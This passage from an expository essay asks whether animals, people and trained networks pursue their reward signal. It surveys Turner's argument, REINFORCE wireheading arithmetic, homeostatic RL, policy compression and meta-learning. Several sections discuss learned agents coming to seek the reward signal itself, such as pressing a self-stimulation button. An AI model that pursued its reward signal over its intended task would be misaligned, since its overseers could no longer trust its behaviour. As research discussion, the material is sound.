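Turner applies the same principle to thoughts. Suppose you eat pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever led you to eat it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or that your friends will be fun. If you weren't thinking about reward, no thought about reward gets stronger. On this account, you come to care about pizza and friends rather than the reward that strengthened those thoughts.

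On this account, an agent that has never triggered its reward signal directly has no learned reason to want to. Suppose a rat can press a food lever, which gives an average reward of 0.8, or an electrode lever, which gives 10, and the probability that it presses the electrode lever is one in a thousand. Until the rat presses the electrode lever, credit assignment does nothing to make that lever attractive, however large its reward.

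But a few presses could undo this protection. If the rat learns by REINFORCE, with a preference for each lever, a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline that stays at 0.8, a single press of the electrode lever raises the probability of pressing it again from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. A second press raises it to about 4 per cent, a third to 19 and a fourth to 51. Turner accepts that an agent that pressed such a button by chance early in training would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

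Turner also points out that a learner to which the convergence theorems applied would become a drug addict, because it would try every action endlessly, including taking the drug. Animals don't do this, so falling short of the maximum reward can protect them from pursuing the signal.

The self-stimulation experiments support the mechanism, since mice learned to press a lever for dopamine after pressing had delivered it. But the experiments don't support the hope that an animal's existing goals will protect it once it has access to self-stimulation. All of Pascoli and colleagues' mice learned to press, even though they had eaten and drunk all their lives before the experiment.

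Turner also suggests that an intelligent agent that cares about its friends can avoid a drug because it foresees that addiction would make it neglect them. The mouse experiments can't test this idea, because the mice couldn't foresee what the lever would do to them, as people often can with drugs. Pascoli and colleagues note that only a fraction of people who use even the most addictive drugs become addicted, but those who do include many who knew the risk and cared about other things.

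A learner might also come to want the signal without ever triggering it directly. Suppose an animal gets rewards from ten different foods equally often. The idea of any one food is active before a tenth of the animal's rewards. If the animal can also represent "the thing that all of these give me", that idea may be active before every reward and receive ten times as much credit. Turner grants that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, but adds that it would also strengthen the rewarded activities.

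To pursue its reward signal as a goal, an animal must represent the signal as something it can predict. Millard and colleagues doubt that brief dopamine signals are experienced as events in everyday learning. But people do notice pleasure and can learn to seek it. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Turner concludes that people usually care about pleasure to some degree.

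Turner later limited the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. The writer gwern objects that even these methods can train a system that plans how to get reward. People plan too, so the argument also has to explain what a planner comes to want.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, proposes that the cortex and striatum learn from scratch during life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply inborn reactions, including reward. In his account, when you consider a plan, a learned critic estimates how appealing the thought of it is. If you carry out the plan, the inborn system provides the real reward, which corrects the critic. The first time you eat a good cake, the idea of cake gains appeal because it was active when the reward arrived, so you make plans to get cake from then on.

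This explains how someone can understand a reward without wanting it. You may know that a drug would produce an enormous reward signal, but your critic has never received that signal and evaluates only the thought of taking the drug, which may be frightening. You could also come to want the signal itself if the idea of it gained credit. Byrnes has said that much of the brain anatomy in an early version was wrong, though he mostly stands by the reasoning behind it.

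Experimenters could test a prediction of Byrnes's account in animals. Suppose a thirsty rat learns that a lever triggers its reward signal, perhaps by watching the lever deliver stimulation to another rat, but has never received any stimulation itself. If planners look up the size of the coming signal, the rat should press the lever as soon as it understands what the lever does. If they rely on a learned critic, the rat should need at least one dose of stimulation first. The difficulty would be showing that the rat had understood the lever's effect before receiving any stimulation.

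### Do people optimise for reward, but badly?

Seth Herd, who claims that people optimise for reward but do it badly, agrees that they seem to pursue the things that have given them reward, such as protecting the people they love. But he thinks they choose these things by predicting reward. Nobody can add up every consequence of a decision, so people imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how good each one feels. Herd suggests that more capable thinkers would predict their future reward more accurately and pursue it more strictly.

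He applies this to a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. An *experience machine* could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank believing you were writing a great novel or making friends. Most people say they would refuse, and Nozick took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Herd argues that people refuse because the suffering of those they would leave behind is so vivid that it outweighs everything else. Suppose the machine offers a hundred good days worth 1 each, and leaving your family is worth −30. The correct total is +70. But if you imagine only two of the good days and the farewell, the average of the three scenes is about −9, so you refuse.

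The problem is the 30 for your family's grief. Once you are in the machine, you won't know they are grieving, so an accurate forecast of your own reward would leave their grief out, apart from any distress you feel before you enter. It counts in your decision only because the thought of it is painful now. Byrnes's critic works this way, since it evaluates thoughts as they occur. Herd would call the result a mistake in predicting reward, while Turner would say that you care about your family.

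These descriptions imply different reactions when someone points out the mistake. If people are trying to maximise reward, reminding them that they will never feel their family's grief should make them more willing to enter. If they care about their family, the reminder should make little difference, and might even make the offer more disturbing. Another participant in the discussion with Herd objected that highly rational people often choose what they hold dear over reward when the two conflict. Herd said he wasn't sure how to test his claim empirically.

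People's refusal to enter the machine is weaker evidence than Nozick hoped, because they may doubt that it would work or dislike giving up the life they know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question and asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Close to half chose to stay when they knew nothing about their real life, which a simple preference for reality doesn't explain.

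Credit assignment reinforces actions that have already led to reward, and nobody has ever entered the experience machine. Even a learner that would never leave after one visit might therefore refuse to enter the first time, just as someone who has never taken heroin may find the idea repellent. A refusal is evidence of what a person wants before any contact with the machine. Accepting wouldn't show that people pursue the reward signal either, because the machine offers experiences such as writing a novel, and someone might want that experience without caring about the signal that accompanies it.

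### Reward as evidence of something else

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind is trying to obtain what he calls *basic value*, and that the reward signal is evidence of that value rather than the goal itself. He compares this to vision. Light on the retina updates your estimate of how far away a tree is, and a reward signal updates your estimate of basic value in the same way.

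De Font-Reaulx offers this as an alternative to two simpler views. The first is that people's goal is the inborn signal itself, which would make love and science only means to it, and the best life one spent pressing a button that triggers it. The second is that people's goal is whatever they have learned to want for its own sake. This view must explain how they learned to want it, since learning seems to require a goal already. On de Font-Reaulx's view, learning changes only people's estimates of what serves a fixed goal.

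A rational agent of this kind would not press the third lever, because it would know that the lever produces misleading evidence, just as you know that a stick only looks bent in water. Reasoning can also change an estimate without any new reward signal. For example, you might want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

De Font-Reaulx shows that temporal-difference learning still works here, given the usual table of states. The learner's estimates converge on the true basic value if the signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically wrong. Suppose a drug has a basic value of 0 but always produces a signal of 1. A learner that treats the signal as accurate will settle on an estimate of 1. To reach 0, it has to know where the signal came from and correct for that.

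People with addictions often know where the signal came from, but knowing doesn't stop them. De Font-Reaulx could reply that some illusions also persist, as when two lines still look unequal after you have measured them. But people who have measured the lines say they are equal and act accordingly, while an addicted person may say the drug isn't worth it and take it anyway. To explain this, his account needs a part of the brain that controls action but isn't corrected by what the person knows, such as the lower levels in Palod and colleagues' model.

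De Font-Reaulx's account is also hard to test because he defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity drives motivation in proportion to its size. Nothing in the outside world has to correspond to it. He imagines a man called Kurt who optimises for holiness, and we could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy. But if Kurt abandoned holiness for a drug, we could say either that the drug had misled him about basic value or that he had been pursuing the signal all along. To help distinguish these explanations, we could tell him that the drug produces a false signal and see whether he still wants it once the craving has passed.

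## Could the shortfalls be optimal for a different reward or a limited brain?

Some of the pigeons described in earlier sections lost a third of their food by matching, and others lost grain by pecking at a light. As Niv observed, such animals may still be optimising. They may be optimising for something other than the reward the experimenter counted, or they may be optimising within the limits of their brains. Either explanation could be right in a particular case, but both make it easier to call almost any behaviour optimal.

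### Why the same pellet is worth less to a full rat

Most models count a pellet as 1 whether the rat is starving or full. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate its reward from the state of the body. The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a preferred level, the *set point*. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points:

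D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control the shape of the function. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose hunger is the rat's only need, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the deficit. A rat that is three pellets short gets these rewards:

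| Pellet | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A fourth pellet would take the rat past its set point and count as a punishment, so a rat that stops after three maximises this reward.

Keramati and Gutkin's model reproduces how animals behave only if n > m > 1. If n equalled m, each of the first three pellets would be worth 1. If m were 1, each need would contribute to the drive separately. With m above 1, needs compete, so the first pellet is worth only 2.9 instead of 5 if the rat is also three units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

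This also gives a reason why the rat mentioned earlier preferred one certain pellet to an even chance of three. If the rat is three pellets short, the certain pellet is worth 5 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. But if it is six pellets short, the certain pellet is worth 11 and the gamble 13.5, so it should gamble. An experimenter who fixed n and m beforehand could test this by making the rat hungrier.

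### When seeking this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy that earns the most of this reward also keeps the body closest to its set points, provided that the animal discounts the future. If time passes in steps, the discounted total of the rewards works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The rat can't change its present drive, D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering its later drives.

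Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero and this link disappears. The total then depends only on where the body starts and ends. Suppose two rats start three pellets short of the set point. One eats three pellets straight away, while the other fasts until it is six short and then eats six. Both end at the set point with an undiscounted total of 9. With γ = 0.9, the first rat's total is 8.5 and the second's is −1.4.

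Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount. But the argument depends on defining reward as a fall in drive. An animal penalised at every step by an amount equal to its drive would have a reason to stay near its set points even without discounting. The guarantee also covers only discounted deviations, so a very impatient animal could earn the maximum reward and still let its body drift far from its set points later.

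The theory can explain behaviour that looks like a mistake. In one experiment, animals received ethanol, which cools the body, after a distinctive cue every day. Over eight days, the ethanol gradually stopped lowering their temperature. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to prepare for the cooling, though an observer who saw only the ninth day would think they were overheating for no reason. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a learner that maximises homeostatic reward learns the same response.

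The animal must also estimate correctly what food will do to its body. Animals taste food long before they digest it, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that they calculate reward from the taste. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. Saccharin would be rewarding by mistake, because it tastes as if it contained calories. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to rats' dopamine responses to salt, which reverse when the rats lack sodium. The drive equation gives the same reversal, since extra salt moves a body with enough sodium away from its set point.

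To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very tasty food, however much the animal needs it. If T is 2, the rat's fourth pellet is worth +1 and its fifth −1, so the rat stops one pellet above its set point. The bonus fits the behaviour but weakens one of the theory's main attractions. The theory ties reward to the stability of the body, which an experimenter can measure, so it avoids the circular definition of reward as whatever animals seek. If a modeller can add a bonus whenever an animal leaves its set point, the definition becomes circular again.

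Under this theory, the pigeons that matched still weren't behaving optimally. They were hungry enough to work for grain, so they were below their set point, and more grain would have reduced their drive. By this measure too, they moved towards a worse pattern of choices.

### Goals as set points

People also work for things their bodies don't need, such as finishing a crossword. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, extend the idea of a set point to goals like these. They start from what they call the reward paradox, which is that an animal's brain has to work out its own reward, whereas a video game gives an artificial player its score directly. They suggest that people represent where they are and where they want to be on many dimensions, including money and social status as well as thirst, and that reward is a reduction in the distance between the two.

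Choosing a goal can also save effort. It would be impossible for a student to compare every possible career by its total future reward. If she first decides to become a lawyer, she can judge each step by whether it brings her closer to that goal.

Whether a behaviour counts as a failure depends on the reward it is measured against. A well-known finding is that taxi drivers tend to stop once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. Suppose a driver wants 200 dollars a day and earns 20 dollars an hour on a slow day and 40 on a busy one. The driver works ten hours on the slow day and five on the busy one, and makes 400 dollars. Splitting the same fifteen hours evenly would have brought in 450. The driver has earned less money than possible, but if the goal is 200 dollars a day, the driver has met it both times.

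Juechems, Summerfield and colleagues tested the idea with a virtual zoo. On each trial, people chose between offers of different numbers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended about equally on what was on offer and on which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, reflected how much a choice restored the balance, regardless of how many animals the person had in total. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex reflected the size of the imbalance.

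The brain activity is suggestive, but people's choices in the zoo can't show that they were pursuing balance for its own sake. With two lions and six elephants, one more lion raises the pay to three, while three more elephants leave it at two. Someone who cared only about money would also take the lion. Juechems and Summerfield accept that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show, and that people do some things simply because they like them.

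An experiment that removed money from the outcome gives better evidence that a goal can work as a reward. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021), people learned which choices led to success, which meant earning points in one condition and getting an unfamiliar abstract image that the researchers had just told them to aim for in the other. People learned similarly in both conditions, and the images produced reward-like signals in brain circuits involving dopamine. People who did better on a separate test of executive function, the ability to hold and follow a plan, also learned better from the images.

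An instruction can give a meaningless picture the role that food or money usually plays in learning. An experimenter who counts only the money may therefore miss part of what a person is learning from. But this explains a particular shortfall only if evidence other than the shortfall itself shows that the person had a goal other than money.

### Why the best reward for a limited learner may not be fitness

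Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, but no animal can learn efficiently if its only reward is the number of its descendants. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward would serve an animal best. They defined the *optimal reward*, for a given learner and range of environments, as the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the learner is trained on it. The learner never has to receive fitness itself as a reward.

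In one simulation, an animal lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness was the amount of time it spent not hungry. Of the rewards tested, the best also favoured not being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. These rewards helped the animal learn to drink first.

In 2010 Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis connected this to the learner's limits. For an agent with no limits, no reward is better than its designer's goal, but a different reward can help an agent with limits. Suppose a rat can plan only two steps ahead and food is five steps away down a corridor. If only food is rewarded, every plan looks equally worthless and the rat wanders. A reward of 0.1 for each step towards the smell of food leads it to the end, though a rat that could plan five steps ahead wouldn't need that reward.

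An animal that approaches a smell when there is no food may therefore have a reward that serves it well in most places. But such rewards can also backfire. If the rat gets a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the smell and no penalty for steps away, it can collect more reward by walking back and forth for ever than by eating.

### Is liking an early guess?

Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that the pleasure of eating is a helpful extra reward of this kind, in a form that avoids the trap. Survival depends on the nutrition in food, but digestion is so slow that it is hard to tell which action to credit. Liking, in Berridge's sense, is an immediate guess at the food's nutritional value based on taste, and the brain can cancel it later if it proves wrong.

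The mathematics comes from *potential-based shaping*, a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues developed for training artificial learners. Each state gets a number φ (phi), a guess at how much reward lies ahead. The prediction error then includes the change in the guess:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Dayan leaves out discounting here. The extra reward along any path that returns to its starting point sums to zero, so walking back and forth earns none.

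Suppose a sweet taste sets φ to 1 until digestion ends, and the animal has learned nothing yet. Its first bite gives an error of +1, so it can immediately learn that whatever it just did was good. If the food is worth 1, the error at digestion is 1 − 1 = 0. If the food has no nutrition, the error is −1, which over many meals cancels the early credit.

In Dayan's simulations, food was available on 30 per cent of trials and its benefit came several steps after the taste. With a perfect guess, the learner worked out much faster what the opportunity to eat was worth. A guess that faded too soon helped at first, then made the estimate dip for a while, but the learner still arrived at the right value.

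Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for tasty food never goes away, so a rat would keep overeating such food indefinitely. On Dayan's account, a rat with enough experience should stop working for a sweet food with no nutrients, even if it still licks its lips at the taste. Dayan cites experiments that separate taste from nutrition by delivering one substance to an animal's mouth and another to its stomach. He concludes that the gut's slower assessment is what drives overeating. This seems to conflict with the finding that thirsty animals didn't learn to peck for water delivered to their stomachs, but water has no nutrients for the gut to assess.

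If Dayan is right, an experimenter who treats pleasure as the reward is measuring only an early, revisable estimate of it. The experimenter would then mistakenly conclude that an animal is failing when it gives up a pleasant taste for better nutrition.

### Doing the best with little information

So far the animal's reward has changed but not its abilities. The limited-brain defence keeps the reward and adds a cost for using information. In *policy compression*, the learner maximises expected reward while keeping its policy simple. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* states the problem as choosing the policy π that maximises

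V^π = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

without letting the following quantity exceed the learner's capacity, C:

I^π(S; A) = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / P(a)]

P(s) is how often each state occurs, and P(a) is how often the learner takes each action overall. I^π(S; A), the *policy complexity*, measures how much the learner's actions depend on the state. It is zero if the learner acts the same way in every state. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* explains the cap with a theorem from information theory that gives the minimum number of bits needed to send a message. If matching each state to its best action takes more bits than the learner has, its actions must depend less on the state.

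A simple example is a rat that is equally likely to see a red or a green light on each trial. It earns one pellet for pressing left under red or right under green. If it always responds correctly, it uses one bit of information per trial and earns one pellet. If it ignores the light, it uses no information and earns half a pellet on average. If it is limited to half a bit, it can still respond correctly 89 per cent of the time. It then gets more than three quarters of the extra reward with half the information, so a few mistakes may be worth accepting.

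The best policy under such a cap is known to have the form

π(a | s) ∝ P(a) e^(βQ(s, a))

where β is larger for a learner with more capacity. Because of P(a), the learner favours actions it takes often, even when the present state calls for another. Repetition of this kind looks like habit, but here it follows from maximising reward with limited information.

### Does limited capacity explain undermatching?

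In *Undermatching Is a Consequence of Policy Compression* (2023), Bilal Bari and Samuel Gershman use this idea to explain why animals' choices are usually closer to even than the matching law predicts. Suppose two baited levers swap reward rates from time to time, and matching would mean giving the left lever 80 per cent of presses in one period and 20 per cent in the other. That takes 0.28 bits of information. A rat limited to 0.1 bits can shift only between 68 and 32 per cent. It presses the poorer lever too often because it can't adjust fully to the period it is in.

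According to the theory, a learner with limited capacity can undermatch or match exactly but can't overmatch, which agrees with the evidence that overmatching is rarely found. Bari and Gershman used data from mice to confirm a new prediction about which conditions make undermatching worse. In people with Parkinson's disease, undermatching was weaker when dopamine levels were higher, which Bari and Gershman interpret as a sign of more complex policies.

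This is a better defence than saying that animals have limits, because it rules out some possible results. But the same undermatching could also come from a synapse that subtracts the wrong average, or from averaging reward over too long. So even if a limited optimiser would fall short in the same way, that doesn't show that the animal was optimising.

Policy compression also fails to explain the kind of matching that loses the most reward. In Sakai and Fukai's task, a learner that ignored its last choice earned 0.25 a trial by matching, when another fixed split would have earned it 0.45. Both splits need zero bits of information about the state, so saving information is no reason to prefer the worse one. Policy compression also doesn't explain why the pigeons with two timers abandoned a better split, since keeping to it would have needed no information about the state. A limit on learning,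 such as a synapse that can't keep a trace for long enough, might explain why they left it, but policy compression doesn't include that limit.

### Mice close to the limit

Experimenters can test whether an animal does as well as its information allows. They calculate how much its choices depend on the state, find the highest reward that any policy could earn with that amount of information, and compare it with what the animal earned.

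Gershman and Lak (2025) did this with mice that turned a wheel to report whether a pattern was on the left or the right. Correct responses to one side earned twice as much water as those to the other, and the side with the larger reward changed between blocks of trials. The mice earned close to the most reward possible for their capacity. Their dopamine responses to reward were also smaller when their policies were more complex. A brain could keep its policy simple by weakening this teaching signal when the policy becomes too complex.

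The comparison does test optimality, because a mouse could have earned much less than its information allowed. But it estimates the mouse's capacity from the same choices it evaluates. A mouse that didn't bother to look at the pattern would seem to have a low capacity, and its choices could appear optimal for that capacity. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure capacity in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another.

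Researchers can also choose the form of a model's penalty for using information. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a penalty that rose with the square of complexity best fitted people's choices. If researchers choose the penalty by how well it fits behaviour, a good fit is less surprising.

Celia Beron and colleagues reported in 2022 on mice that chose between two ports, one of which was more likely to give water. The better port changed from time to time. Unlike an ideal observer who calculates the odds after every trial, the mice repeated choices when the evidence favoured a switch, and sometimes chose apparently at random. Yet they earned nearly the maximum reward while switching less often than the ideal observer.

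Such delays lose a mouse little water. Suppose the good port gives a drop of water on 80 per cent of trials and the bad one on 20 per cent, with a 2 per cent chance that the ports swap on each trial. An observer who is 90 per cent sure that the left port is the good one should stay after one failure and switch after two in a row. A mouse that stays for one extra trial loses an average of about 0.18 of a drop. Since the ports swap only about once every 50 trials, one such delay per swap reduces its water by roughly half a per cent.

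Switching might be tiring, in which case the experimenter's definition of reward didn't account for fatigue. Or the mice might be saving mental effort. Beron and colleagues also showed that three models of the behaviour were mathematically equivalent: a form of reinforcement learning, Bayesian inference with a tendency to repeat choices, and a statistical summary of recent choices and rewards. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone which of these processes the mice used.

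In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained very small artificial networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks, without assuming that the subjects optimise or learn by any particular rule. The networks had only one to four units, but they often predicted choices better than the usual models and about as well as much larger networks. Their small size let the researchers see how each choice and reward changed a network's preference. They found patterns that standard models leave out. For example, the learning rate and the tendency to repeat a choice both varied with the current preference.

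If a standard model mistakes an animal's systematic strategy for noise, a theory that attributes the noise to a limit on the brain is explaining something that isn't there. The networks were small, which suggests that remembering a few quantities is enough to produce the behaviour. But the tasks were also simple, so the animals may have been able to remember more.

### Any behaviour is optimal for some reward

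In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a basic problem with inferring reward from behaviour. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every policy earns the same total, so whatever an animal does is optimal. Less trivially, we could assign a reward of 1 to whatever the animal does in each state and 0 to everything else. A pigeon that loses grain by pecking a lit key is behaving optimally if pecking the key is worth more to it than the grain.

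Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This criterion helps to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that the animal is maximising any of them.

Having several goals makes the problem worse. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, point out that goals such as speed and accuracy conflict, and that there are usually many equally good compromises. These form the *Pareto front*, where an animal can do better at one goal only by doing worse at another. The weight given to each goal depends on the individual and can change with the situation, so a quick, careless mouse and a slow, careful one may both be optimal.

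An animal still fails this test if it could be both faster and more accurate. It is then not on the front, and no weighting of speed and accuracy makes it optimal. But the experimenter must say in advance which goals count. Otherwise, someone can always explain the failure by claiming that the animal was also pursuing a third goal, such as saving effort.

### Can an animal fail a test of consistency?

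Economists face the same objection, since they can't observe what a purchase is worth to the buyer. They deal with it by using *revealed preference theory* to test whether choices are consistent. If a monkey picks apple juice when it could have had grape, it shouldn't later pick grape when apple is also available. If it prefers apple to grape and grape to water, it should prefer apple to water. An animal that breaks these rules isn't maximising any fixed ranking of the drinks, whatever the drinks are worth to it.

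Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz tested this with rhesus monkeys in 2017. The monkeys chose repeatedly between bundles containing different amounts of two liquids. The researchers looked for bundles that a monkey chose equally often, which showed how much of one liquid it would give up for more of the other, and drew curves connecting them. The curves didn't cross, and they predicted choices that the researchers hadn't used to draw them. A monkey's choice could vary from trial to trial, but how often it chose each bundle showed a consistent order of preference, even when the number of options changed.

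The monkeys could have failed, but how impressive their success is depends on the difficulty of the test. An animal that chose at random, once between each pair of bundles, would be consistent three times in four with three bundles but only about once in fifty times with six. Correctly predicting new choices is even stronger evidence, because it requires the right trade-offs as well as a consistent order.

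The objection that any behaviour is optimal for some reward is wrong if the reward must depend only on what the animal gets and must make some options worth more than others. If the reward can also depend on what the animal has just had, the objection applies again. A monkey that picks apple juice first and grape juice later may be inconsistent, or it may have had enough apple juice. The homeostatic theory predicts how the worth of each drink should change with thirst, so an experimenter can test this prediction by measuring thirst.

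Like the records of the four successful rats in the first section, the result doesn't show how the animal chooses. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues therefore say that the monkeys behaved "as if" they maximised utility.

More importantly for matching, each of the monkeys' choices led directly to a drink and didn't change how much later choices would yield. The pigeons with two timers went wrong when their choices affected how much food they could get later. An animal could therefore pass every test with bundles of juice and still choose badly when its choices affect later rewards.

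Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by first offering hungry pigeons direct choices between amounts of grain, then using the preferences they found to predict what the same birds would do with the timers. If the birds consistently chose more grain in the first task but drifted towards less in the second, a defender of optimality would have to explain why they valued grain differently in the second task. Neither the homeostatic theory nor policy compression explains this.

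## Can a learning rule that plans nothing train a system that pursues reward?

REINFORCE strengthens actions followed by reward, but it makes no forecasts and has no goal. The writer gwern, whose objection to Turner came up earlier, thinks a brain or a machine trained this way could still aim at reward, because a rule that only adjusts connections can build a network that does its own learning and choosing. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

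### What happens when the payoffs swap

gwern takes an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, in which two networks face the same choice between two options. Suppose the options are levers. The good lever gives a pellet on half of all presses, the bad lever never gives one, and on each trial there is a 2 per cent chance that the levers swap.

The simpler network has no memory. REINFORCE trains it while the left lever is good, until it presses left 99 times in 100. Training then stops and the levers swap. The network keeps pressing left and gets almost no reward. Even if training resumes and the levers don't swap again, the network needs over 2,000 trials (with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline) to get back to pressing both levers equally often, because it so rarely presses the one that is now good.

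The other network is *recurrent*, meaning its activity on one trial feeds into its activity on the next. On every trial it receives its last choice and last reward as inputs. The same rule trains it on levers that keep swapping, and then training stops. When the levers next swap, this network presses the old one a few times without success, then abruptly switches to the other, although none of its connections has changed.

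REINFORCE produces this ability by adjusting whatever determines the network's choices. The network without memory has only a fixed preference for one lever to adjust, but the recurrent network also has connections that carry past results into the next choice, so training shapes how it reacts to results. On levers that keep swapping, any fixed preference earns an average of 0.25 pellets a trial, while changing levers after five failures in a row earns about 0.43. Adjustments that move the network towards changing levers at the right time therefore bring more reward, and REINFORCE keeps them.

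Five failures is the right number for these levers. After a pellet, the network can be certain that it has just pressed the good lever. Each failure after that is twice as likely on the bad lever as on the good one, and the levers may also have swapped since. The probability that the network is now on the bad lever rises like this:

| Failures in a row | Probability of being on the bad lever |
|---|---|
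| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 55% |

After the fifth failure, the other lever is the better choice. The network can keep track of failures without changing its connections, because each failure raises its activity and each pellet resets it.

The good lever must switch sides during training, which is easy to miss in gwern's description. If the left lever had always been the good one, the recurrent network would not have needed its memory.

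gwern describes the trained network as equivalent to a Bayesian model of the environment, which works out when changing levers will bring more reward. But a simple counter of failures would behave in the same way here, and gwern points out that a line of code could replace the network. An abrupt switch therefore shows that the network has learned how to respond to reward, but not that it forecasts reward.

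### Networks that learn with frozen connections

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on pairs of options whose reward probabilities changed every 100 trials. After 20,000 such episodes, they froze the connections and tested the networks on new pairs. The networks earned more reward than two standard algorithms, but less than the optimal method. These results came from the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical network may have done worse. When the researchers removed the reward input, the networks chose no better than chance.

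*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if this kind of training reaches its optimum, the network behaves like a learner that makes the best possible use of its experience, even though its connections no longer change.

Another task required giving up some reward to gain information. Of ten options, one paid 5 and the others paid 1, and the option that paid 5 changed between episodes. An eleventh option paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which option paid 5. A first guess among the ten would earn 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh. The trained network chose the eleventh option first and then the option that paid 5 on its four remaining choices, for an average total of 20.55.

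This behaviour looks like planning but could be a fixed routine. The informative option was always in the same place, so the network could have learned to choose it first and then choose whichever option its payoff indicated. The same doubt applies to the two-step task, where a network trained by a model-free rule made the choices that researchers usually attribute to planning. The network could have learned to choose symbol B after winning on the blue screen, without working out where B leads. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other interpretations.

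### Does dopamine train a second learner in the brain?

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) propose that the brain contains a learner of this kind. They treat the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus as a recurrent network that receives recent actions and rewards as input. In their account, dopamine carries a prediction error that slowly adjusts the network's synapses. Because the brain faces many related tasks, this slow learning produces a second, faster learner that works through the network's activity.

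In the simulations, the fast learner could differ greatly from the rule that trained it. In an experiment by Timothy Behrens and colleagues, people adjusted their choices faster when payoffs changed often. A trained network did the same with its connections frozen, and 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. The network's effective learning rate was orders of magnitude larger than the rate of 0.00005 used to train its connections.

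The theory also explains why dopamine sometimes responds to changes an animal has not yet experienced. In one experiment, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right, and only one side gave juice. When the rewarded side switched, a monkey that had seen the change on one side immediately showed a different dopamine response to the other. A learner that stored a separate value for each side would have had to try both sides first. In the model, the prefrontal network has learned that the sides are linked, and it supplies the prediction that dopamine cells use to compute their error.

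Wang and Kurth-Nelson also reproduced a 1949 result by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and replaced them with a new pair after six trials. The monkeys were slow at first, but after many pairs they needed only one trial to know which object to choose. The simulated network learned to do the same with pictures.

These simulations were meant to reproduce broad patterns, not to fit the data closely. They also trained the network with backpropagation, which brains probably can't do. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* partly addresses this problem by training networks with a different rule, RECOLLECT. It compares those networks with 48 rats that chose between two arms of a maze while the rewarded arm kept reversing. The rats adapted to later reversals in fewer trials,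 so they had learned something about reversals as well as which arm was rewarded.

### Learning from reward when synapses can't strengthen

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) looked for the two kinds of learning in mice. Thirsty mice licked one of two spouts for water. In some blocks of trials, the chance that an empty spout would be refilled was 60 per cent on one side and 10 per cent on the other, and in other blocks it was 52.5 and 17.5 per cent. The better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice learned to let recent rewards guide their choices.

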